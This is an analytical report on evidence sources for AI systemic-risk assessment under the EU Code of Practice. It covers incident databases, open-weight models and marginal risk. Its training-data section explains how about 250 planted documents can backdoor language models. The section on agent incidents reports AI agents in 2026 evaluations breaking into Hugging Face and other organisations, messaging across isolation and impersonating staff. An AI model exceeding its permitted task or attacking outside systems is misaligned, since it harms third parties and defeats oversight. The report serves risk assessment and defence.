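The *International AI Safety Report* could replace much of the first, broad search that a company makes when it identifies risks. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, reviewed it. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its sections on individual risks also describe gaps in the evidence, which can help the company decide where to search in more depth.

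The *Report* cannot replace the later search on a specific risk, mainly because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. On biological weapons, it said that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could give substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed. It also mentioned an uplift study, co-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet out. This was probably the Hong trial, which appeared about two weeks after the *Report*. A company that relied on the *Report* alone in March would have had a more alarming picture of what novices could do than the newest evidence supported. For other capabilities, the delay makes models look weaker than they are. According to the *Report*, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and a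 figure rising that fast is soon out of date.

The *Report* also uses the term "systemic risks" differently from the AI Act, and includes a footnote warning of this. It applies the term to the effects of widespread AI use on the labour market and human autonomy, and puts biological weapons and cyberattacks under "malicious use". The 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. A company may still need to consider them, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

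Finally, the *Report* describes its drafting and expert review but gives no search strings or inclusion rules. Although readers have good reason to trust the writers' judgement, they cannot check which studies the writers looked for and rejected.

### Open-source intelligence

Research papers rarely cover criminals' latest activity, so a company needs open-source intelligence to track it. In the hospital scenario, adverts on criminal forums show which AI tools are for sale and at what price, and malware reports by security firms show whether attackers use them. Public procurement records can show how many hospitals still run old software, which affects both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.

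These sources vary widely in quality, so analysts grade them. A common scheme, the Admiralty system, gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst cannot judge. The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. An anonymous seller's claim that his chatbot writes undetectable ransomware would start at F6. If a security firm with a good record then obtained the tool and found that it worked, analysts might grade the firm's report B2, and a second, independent analysis could raise it to B1.

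The second analysis must be independent. Ten news articles that repeat one firm's blog post are still one source, and the firm may profit from the alarm because it sells protection. Outsiders can seldom confirm reports from AI companies, because usually only the company that runs a model can see the conversations behind a report. This applies to the company security analyses that Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks.

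Forums are also a poor basis for estimating N, the number of attacks attempted in a year. The most capable groups have little reason to advertise, and many buyers never attack anyone. A rise in adverts from one quarter to the next is more informative than the total, if the company searches the same forums the same way each time. It should also save dated copies, because posts disappear.

Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 can also cover known malware and public forums, so one team could do both jobs.

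### Reviews of training data

Training data deserves a separate review because model evaluations can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. An attacker can create a backdoor by planting documents on websites from which developers collect training data. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* therefore asks developers to cover data poisoning in their threat analyses and to update these regularly.

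Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, about 600 times less than the 0.1% in earlier work. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far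 more than their share when the team poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds.

This makes spot checks almost useless. If k of the M documents in a dataset are poisoned, a reviewer who reads n documents at random has a chance of about

1 − (1 − k/M)^n

of seeing at least one of them. At 1,000 words or word fragments per document, the largest model's training data would come to roughly 250 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be one in a million. A reviewer who read 100,000 documents would have a 10% chance of coming across one, and would still have to recognise it. A 95% chance would take about three million documents. The odds get worse as datasets grow, because the attacker does not need to plant any more.

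A useful review therefore has to use automated scans of the whole dataset and records of where each part came from, who could have edited it and whether it has changed since collection. However, Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a planted response that appeared nowhere in its training data, so even a full search for the harmful text would have found nothing. They recommend further research on detecting backdoors in the finished model as well as on filtering the data.

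The experiment does not show that anyone could sabotage a commercial model with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more harmful one might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that companies carry out before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. For a company's risk assessment, the finding mainly rules out the argument that its dataset is too large for a small attacker to matter.

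## Incident databases and records of past harm

Incident records show what has already gone wrong outside testing. In the hospital scenario, a company would want to know whether criminals have used AI in ransomware attacks, how they used it and how often. Public incident databases can help answer the first two questions, but they are unreliable for estimating how often it happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unrecorded or how often people use AI without causing harm.

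### How the main collections work

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named people, and most of those who described their methods submitted cases they happened to read about. The database then held 1,460 incidents. By mid-November its latest report concerned incident number 1828, although incident numbers are not an exact count of incidents.

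The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". According to its editorial guide, the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true. They record a danger that has not yet led to a known harm as an "issue", and near copies of a known incident as "variants". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, the 2022 paper that proposed these categories, explains that editors have to choose between describing each incident in depth and covering every similar case.

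The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds its entries automatically. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. In an incident, AI has directly or indirectly led to harm, while in a hazard it plausibly could. The models also tag the type of harm, the people affected and how independently the AI system acted. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and about 18,900 entries in total by mid-November.

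Automation makes this collection the largest, but also very mixed. On 9 and 10 November the monitor labelled job cuts at the airline Qantas an incident. It labelled Norway's limits on new data centres and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components hazards. A company that used the total as a measure of danger would count these too.

AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also has a broad scope. It covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Anyone can submit a case, which is reviewed before publication, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

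The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AIID. It uses a language model to rate the severity of ten types of harm from the AIID's reports. It also records the stage of the AI system's life at which the problem arose, whether anyone intended the harm, and the type of risk involved. A company that finds the same case in both the AIID and the tracker therefore has only one source for it.

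MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue by the American non-profit MITRE, mainly covers attacks on AI systems themselves. Its case studies break each attack into the attacker's steps, which is useful for risk modelling. Some describe exercises by researchers, so the number of cases is not a count of real harm.

### Gaps, duplicates and disagreements

An incident has to pass six stages to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as a cause, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. The pass rates multiply, so if 89% of cases got through each stage, about half would reach the database (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). At 61% per stage, only about 5% would.

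Incident databases are much more likely to record some kinds of harm than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral within hours, but people might never find out that a credit-scoring model had penalised their postcode, especially in a country where few people speak English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies for this reason. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could be due to faults in its products, their enormous number of users or attention from journalists, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

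Editors' own research also affects the numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July. More than a dozen concerned Kosovo, because reports of AI-generated election videos had led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. It is at least as likely that a similar search elsewhere would have found similar videos as that Kosovo faced a wave of attacks, so a company studying harmful manipulation could misread these entries.

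Duplicates can distort a count even more. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit months later can become a new incident. Later coverage can also make dates misleading. An entry dated 10 November 2026 is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. The monitor labels the entry an incident, so a monthly count would put the June breach in November.

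People who read the same reports often disagree about how serious an incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A disagreement of three points on the scale counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Their kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the AI Act.

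MIT also tested eight language models against the labels that the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Four of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. With revised instructions, the best model matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five sets of categories. However, MIT had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents it used for the test, and the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, which was easy to match.

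More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because the underlying reports are often vague. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. A company should therefore read the original reports of any case its assessment depends on, and use severity scores to find cases rather than to measure severity.

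### What the number of recorded cases can show

A single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible. An AIID entry from July 2026 describes a ransomware operation, JADEPUFFER, that was reportedly driven by a language model and targeted a business's live database. If the original reports are accurate, a company assessing systemic risk can no longer treat AI-driven extortion as hypothetical. The reports may also show which steps the model carried out and where people had to help, which the company can use in its hospital scenario. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that incident reports can be used to discover new risks and check whether safety measures work.

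Estimating how often a harm occurs is much harder. Suppose a company finds twelve recorded cases of criminals using AI to extort hospitals. The true number is 24 if half of all such cases reach the databases, but 240 if only 5% do. The company seldom knows which figure is closer, and hospitals have good reasons to keep quiet about an attack.

Comparing two databases can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Suppose one has 80 cases, the other has 60, and 24 appear in both. The first database contains 24 of the second one's 60 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all cases, the total is

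80 × 60 / 24 = 200.

The two databases contain 116 different cases between them, so if the total is 200, 84 would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

The method assumes that a case in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. AI databases violate this assumption because the AIID and AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A widely reported case is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If half of all cases never reached the press, the estimate of 200 would cover only the other half, and the true total would be 400.

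Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the company recognised only 12 of the 24 shared cases because the two databases described them differently, its estimate would double to 400. Insurance claims or police records would make a better second source than another collection of news articles, if the company could get access to them.

Even a correct total of incidents would not show how dangerous the technology is, because calculating a rate also requires the number of uses. Mengesha and colleagues found two AIID entries from 2024 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and twelve from 2025. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The estimated share of bad responses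 therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of database entries increased sixfold.

These estimates are rough because they rest largely on OpenAI's figures for its own users, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. But their example shows how a technology can become safer per use while the total harm and the number of recorded cases both rise.

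To avoid mixing up these quantities, Mengesha and colleagues suggest first specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For the hospital scenario, a company could ask how many ransomware attacks on European hospitals each year are carried out using a general-purpose model. The researchers recommend giving no estimate if experts cannot agree on one or can only give a range that spans more than a factor of a hundred. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks, because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

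### Rare catastrophes and near misses

No database contains an AI-enabled attack that killed thousands of people, but this is only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If the probability of such an attack were 2% a year, four years would pass without one 92% of the time (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). Yet if an attack killed 10,000 people, the expected toll at that probability would be 200 deaths a year. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without an attack rule out only annual probabilities above about 53%.

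This calculation also assumes that the probability is the same every year. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so the early years provide little information about the risk from a new model.

Near misses are more informative because they are more frequent. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a company knew of ten near misses a year, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of turning into a catastrophe, the annual probability of a catastrophe would be about 5%. The 1 in 200 figure is a judgement, but experts can at least base it on which safeguards failed in real events, which one held, and how close that one came to failing.

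Near misses are the least likely events to reach a database. There is no victim to complain, and often only the company that ran the model can see what happened. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AIID, noted that the incidents with the most coverage tend to be more damaging or sensational.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. These incidents are a good test of incident records because some happened during evaluations, when companies are supposed to be watching closely.

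The best-documented incident took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and outside researchers published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and nearly 700 had joined the attack, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

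On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The first breach occurred in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

In March, an internal agent in real use at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who had no permission to see it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) did not list the case until May at the earliest.

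In late October, AI agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was running in safety tests tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch's report reached the AI Incident Database (AIID) on 15 November. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch did not name them because it had not verified which models were involved.

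In two of these cases, the public learned of the incident from the organisation the agents had targeted. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, or had chosen to say nothing, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all. The databases added further delay. Atherton's roundup of 11 August left out several agent incidents from late July because the editors had processed them after its cut-off, although they were already in the database. A company that relied on the roundup would have missed some of the year's most relevant evidence.

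### What other companies should have updated

Suppose another company had a similarly capable agent on the EU market at the end of August. It would have needed to revise its scenarios first. Cyber offence scenarios usually begin with a criminal, but the Hugging Face incident began with a test that went wrong and involved no criminal. N in the formula for expected harm is then the number of times the company runs its agents under such conditions, which it can count. If it did so 100,000 times a year and one run in 50,000 caused a breach, it should expect two breaches a year.

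The Hugging Face case also shows why such a calculation can fail. Nearly 60% of the agents took part, but they were communicating, so their decisions were not 700 independent events. A company that treated them as independent would be far too confident in its estimate. It should allow for one agent's behaviour spreading to hundreds of others, which makes a single breach more damaging.

Next, the company should have searched its own logs. Anthropic's earliest breach was more than three months old when it became public, so another company could easily have had one without noticing. Until the company had searched, the absence of known incidents was weak evidence that its tests were safe. It should also have checked that its test environments were isolated, and widened its safety margin if it could not be sure.

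These incidents could be relevant to the company even though they happened in someone else's test environment, because models with similar training could share a tendency to go beyond the permitted task. The company can test its own model for that. The test environments were partly at fault, particularly at Anthropic, which had misconfigured its evaluations, and another developer's network settings are not evidence about the company's own.

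It should not have concluded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more dangerous than those of companies that had disclosed nothing. A company may disclose nothing because no incidents occurred, because it did not look for them, or because it did not report those it found.

### Incident duties and confidentiality

Measure 9.1 of the Code requires Signatories to review incident databases and similar sources, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models where to report an incident. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, so they can go back to old cases when a new pattern appears.

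An incident at another company can also force a Signatory to reopen its own assessment. Under Measure 7.6, a Signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model". Measure 1.3, which covers the Framework, has a stricter trigger, because the incident must be likely to indicate that the risks of at least one of the company's models are unacceptable. This difference suggests that an incident such as the one at Hugging Face could require other companies to update their Model Reports even if their Frameworks were still sound. Measure 7.6 requires the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds.

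Whether a model counts as similar depends on the information available to the company. A rival could compare its own agents with the ones involved in OpenAI's report, but it could not do this with Epoch's report, which did not name the models. A company with a publicly available frontier model could still have asked Trajectory whether its model was one of them.

The fullest accounts of serious incidents go to the AI Office. A Signatory must send a first report within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property. The period begins when the Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a breach it never notices has no deadline. If the Hugging Face intrusion was a serious breach, OpenAI's first report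 was due by 25 July. The final report is due within 60 days of the Signatory resolving the incident and must include a root cause analysis.

Other companies do not normally see these reports. The fourth recital in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter places them under the confidentiality rules of Article 78 of the AI Act. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one in the EU has a mandate to combine such reports or share them publicly. Other companies therefore have to rely on the press and on databases that draw on it. Medicines regulators and some banks, by contrast, pool their records of harm or loss.

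The gap is even wider for near misses. The Code requires a company to mention them in an incident report only if they are part of a pattern probably connected to a serious incident. A near miss at one company can therefore oblige its competitors to update their Model Reports, even though the company has no duty to tell them about it.

Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, and companies might be less candid if rivals could read their full reports. But a warning can be useful without naming the company or describing its technology. In July the AI Office could have told Signatories that agents had escaped from a test environment and recommended that they check their own. Under Measure 2.1, the Signatories would then have had to consider that information when identifying risks.

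## Other providers' models as comparative evidence

Companies cannot read one another's incident reports, but they can learn much from a market analysis of competitors' models, one of the methods listed in Measure 3.1. If a rival's model can already write working attack code, the company's own model may be able to as well. Attackers can also use the rival's model, which affects how much harm a new model would add.

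### A market analysis step by step

Suppose a company is about to release a model and wants to know how far it could help a criminal group get in an attack on a hospital's network. The company first chooses models to compare it with. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a "similar model" as one that the company assumes, based on the public and private information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The similar model need not carry systemic risk itself, so a smaller model that is unusually good at programming could qualify. A sensible selection would include the most capable rival, a few models with similar general scores, the company's own previous model and the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The company should choose them before it looks at the results, because otherwise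 it could pick the comparisons that suit it.

The provider then collects test results for other providers' models. System cards, which developers publish when they release a model, can describe tests of dangerous capabilities in detail, but the developer chooses what to include. Government institutes and research organisations often put several models through the same test, which makes their results easier to compare, though their evaluations may cover fewer models and appear later. Leaderboards cover many models and are usually up to date, but most rank models on general skills such as mathematics, and a high rank is weak evidence that a model can break into a network.

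Published results are rarely directly comparable, so for each one the company should record the model version, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were active, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

Suppose an institute has built a simulated network attack with 30 steps. It gave a model from a company's rival 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt, and the model completed 18 steps on average. The company gave its own model 10 million tokens, and it completed 12. The rival's larger token budget may explain the gap. If the rival's model completed only 11 steps with 10 million tokens, the two models are about equal on the same budget, and the company's model might reach 19 steps with 100 million. That figure is an extrapolation, so the company should rerun its test with 100 million tokens.

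The number of attempts can distort a comparison just as much. If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). One developer could report 10% and another 65% for equally capable models. With small samples, the difference between three successes in ten attempts and one in ten could also easily be due to chance.

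Finally, the company infers what its own model may be able to do. If a rival's comparable model completes the attack, the company should assume that its own might as well, and a much lower score in its own tests would be a reason to look for under-elicitation. A failure by the rival's model is less informative because it sets no upper limit on what the new model can do.

The way people use competitors' models also affects how a company has to test its own. Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires evaluations to match the model's expected use. This includes the tools and software that people currently use with similar models, if the company knows about them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. For example, if competitors' customers are known to run coding agents for hours at a time, a company that cannot rule out the same use of its model can't test it only as a chatbot.

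### Where the comparison misleads

A company knows its own model best and can test it with its safeguards switched off. When it tests a rival's model through the public interface, the model may refuse to help. A low score then reflects those refusals, and an attacker who got round them might find the model very capable. Outsiders may also have weaker tools than the developer or less experience with the model. A company can reduce these differences by testing both models with their safeguards on, but it then learns less about what either could do without them.

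Contamination makes models look better than they are. It occurs when the questions of a benchmark, with their answers, end up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Its score would be

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 40% = 58%.

A model that would otherwise score below 50% on a benchmark can score above it if the test questions were in its training data. A rival that scores 50% without this contamination would still be the more capable of the two. Developers can check their own training data for the questions but usually can't check a competitor's, so private or newly written tests are a better basis for comparison.

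Saturated benchmarks hide differences between models. If faulty questions limit scores to about 95%, two models that both score 94% may still be far apart on harder tasks. A company arguing that its model is no more capable than a rival's has to use a test on which both models score well below the highest achievable score.

Developers also choose which results to publish. They have commercial reasons to publish their best programming scores and some reason to leave out an alarming result on bioweapons. A company can compare a rival's latest system card with the previous one to see which tests were dropped. The new model may have done badly on a dropped test, or the developer may have replaced the test with a harder one.

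Models with similar scores can also have different propensities. Two models might both complete 12 steps of the simulated attack, but one stops at the edge of the network it has permission to attack and the other continues into a neighbouring one. A count of completed steps does not measure this difference, and several of the agent incidents in the summer of 2026 involved behaviour of this kind. Propensities depend heavily on the later stages of training, which companies rarely describe in enough detail for a competitor to judge whether its own model would behave the same way. When a competitor's model misbehaves, a company therefore has good reason to test its own model for the same behaviour rather than infer the result.

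Even a fair comparison of scores says little about harm, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues illustrated for biology benchmarks.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can block accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. It loses these options once the parameters are public. Users can then remove the safeguards through further training and run their copies without supervision, and no one can recall the copies. A capable open-weight model therefore raises p₀, the chance that an attack succeeds without the model under assessment, for every company. p₀ will not fall again unless hospitals improve their defences.

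How quickly a closed model stops adding attacks depends on the lag between its release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. If a closed model adds 20 successful attacks a year and the lag is six months, it would add about ten attacks before criminals could get the same help from a free model. After that it would add few or none, although the total number of attacks would stay high. The lag is also the time hospitals have to find and fix the flaws that the closed model can exploit.

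A simple way to estimate the lag is to average how long the first open-weight model took to match each closed model's score. This estimate can be too low because it leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. If three closed models were matched after four, five and six months, the average is five months. If a fourth is still unmatched after eleven months, the average for all four will be at least six and a half. Developers who train their models to do well on public benchmarks can also make the lag look shorter than it is on real tasks.

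The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models may differ from one field to another, so a company needs an estimate of the lag for the specific risk it is assessing. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology papers from an open-weight model's training data but leave in material on software flaws. The model could then match the best closed models at hacking long before it did so in biology.

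A leading company's closed release can also shorten the lag before an open-weight equivalent appears, if the company publishes its methods or other developers train on its model's answers. A company that counts only the attacks committed with its own model during the lag would then underestimate its contribution.

Commitment 6 of the Code, on protection against theft and unauthorised access, exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The Code doesn't specify whether the exemption covers a model that is worse at most tasks but better at finding software flaws. A thief would gain something from stealing such a model, so an interpretation based on the chapter's purpose would deny it the exemption. The exemption applies only to Commitment 6, so the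 company must still assess the model's risks and reduce them where necessary.

### Safe reference models

Other models can also reduce a company's duties if they are safe. Appendix 2.1 of the European Commission's chapter sets three conditions for a "safe reference model":

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
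- The company has sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Under Appendix 2.2, a new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" relative to this reference model if it meets three conditions. The company must not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of the lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks for general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. There must also be no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher. The company decides this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for harmful manipulation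 but not for cyber offence.

If the model qualifies, the company does not have to appoint independent external evaluators for that risk or give them free access to the model after its release. It may also be exempt from publishing a summary of its Model Report. It must still gather external evidence, run its own evaluations and send the full report to the AI Office.

The requirement that all scores be equal or lower is stricter than it looks. If two models are equally capable and small random errors decide which scores higher, the new model has only a 1 in 256 chance of scoring lower on every one of eight independent benchmarks. The Code therefore allows a negligible margin of error and lets companies disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk.

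Small increases in capability can add up, however, because Appendix 2 does not clearly prevent a model that qualifies and completes its own assessment from serving as the reference for the next one. If each model in a series of ten were 2% more capable than the one before, the last would be about 22% more capable than the original. A company could avoid this problem by also comparing each new model with the original reference.

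The visibility condition makes it very difficult to use a competitor's model as the reference. The Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information, including the parameters, needed to carry out the full assessment itself. A closed model's system card doesn't provide this information. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, but usually without complete records of its training data or the developer's internal test results. The Code also requires a Model Report for reference models released since July 2025, which is a further obstacle to using those from companies outside the Code, such as Meta.

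A company can argue that it has sufficient visibility into another provider's model even where the Code does not assume this, but it must then use a safety margin wide enough to cover what it doesn't know. The argument is most plausible for close partners, or for a company that has bought another developer and has access to its files. Most companies will use one of their own earlier models as the reference.

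A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, which is a long time if the incident exposed a weakness that both models share.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk that would exist without it. In the hospital scenario, this is the expected harm from the earlier formula, N × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

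Supporters of this measure can point out that it describes what a company's decision would change. If criminals can get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one does not protect hospitals, and it deprives their security staff of a defensive tool. A measure that ignored p₀ would also attribute to the model attacks that criminals could carry out with a search engine. The Code's wording gives this view some support. Its description of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which is hard for a new model to do if those barriers are already low. The exemption in Commitment 6 also makes most sense as a judgement about marginal risk.

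The main objection is that small additions can produce a large total for which no company is responsible. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and 30 succeed without AI. Five companies then release models in turn, each slightly better than the last and each adding ten successful attacks. If every company accepts up to 15 additional successful attacks, all five releases pass, and the yearly total rises from 30 to 80. The later companies compare their models with a baseline that earlier releases have already raised.

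If all five models are equally capable and on sale at the same time, any one of them would be enough to raise the total to 80. Each company can then say that its marginal risk is zero, because without its model criminals would use one of the other four. But together the five models cause 50 additional attacks a year.

A company could deal with this by reporting two figures, one comparing its model with the alternatives available today and the other comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as what criminals could achieve without any general-purpose model. In the example, every company would report the same 50 attacks as its second figure. Dividing them equally would assign ten to each company, but this is a convention about responsibility and doesn't predict what would happen if one company withdrew.

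Marginal risk also depends on whether the alternatives are real substitutes. A rival's model may be just as capable but expensive or difficult to use, so the company's product, if cheap and popular, could increase N, the number of attempts, even if it did not change the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A closed model is also a less durable baseline than an open-weight one, because its provider can improve its safeguards at any time, which would lower p₀ and raise the marginal risk of the company's own model.

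The measure works poorly for loss of control. One company's agent escaping supervision does not make another company's escaped agent less harmful. The two might even make each other harder to stop, in which case a dangerous rival model is a reason for more caution.

### The AI Office's position on marginal-risk clauses

Some companies' Frameworks may go further and include "marginal-risk clauses", which the Signatory Taskforce discussed at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. According to a summary of the AI Office's report on the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), these clauses indicate that a company could consider deploying unsafe models if competitors begin to push the frontier by doing so. The AI Office emphasised that companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards.

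The summaries differ on what such a clause would allow. One CADE article described a company advancing its model's capabilities in response to competitors, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* referred to a change in the company's approach to safety. The difference matters because a company could release a more capable model and keep all its safeguards, or drop a safeguard from the model it already sells.

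None of these summaries explains what counts as exceptional or what evidence is enough. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, which dates the AI Office's report to 3 August, adds that a company must document which rival model it relies on and which checks it will still carry out. It also claims that the AI Office may reject the evidence but has not yet presented a final method for judging it. Uuk and CADE mention none of this, so it may be the article's own interpretation.

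The Code's text supports a narrow reading of these clauses. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if the systemic risks stemming from its model are acceptable, and Measure 4.1 requires it to justify how its criteria ensure this. A competitor's unsafe release can show that a new model would add little harm, but the company would still have to show that the harm is acceptable.

Under Appendix 2, a company needs detailed knowledge of a safe model before it can skip external evaluations of a similar one, so it would be odd if it could relax its safeguards because of a rival's unsafe model that it knew only from press reports. Before relaxing them, it should at least test the rival's model in the relevant scenario, with the safeguards that real users encounter, and ask the developer whether a fix is coming. It should also set a date for reviewing the decision, because the justification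 no longer holds if the rival withdraws or repairs its model.

The company's incentives are another reason to demand good evidence. A capable rival model is a warning about what the company's own model might be able to do. But when the company invokes a marginal-risk clause, it can use the same rival as an excuse, so it benefits from making that rival look as dangerous as possible.

### Trade secrets and competition law

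Companies could make better comparisons if they exchanged their unpublished test results. Signatories recognise in recital (e) of the chapter that they may agree to share information relevant to systemic risks, provided that they protect sensitive information and comply with EU law. But the Code does not oblige them to share it with one another, and what they send to the AI Office remains confidential.

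A company's training methods, unpublished test results and filter designs can be trade secrets. EU law generally allows a competitor to study and test a publicly available product, although a valid contract can restrict this. A company that wants to test a rival's model therefore has to read the terms of use first, and may need the rival's permission for tests that resemble an attack.

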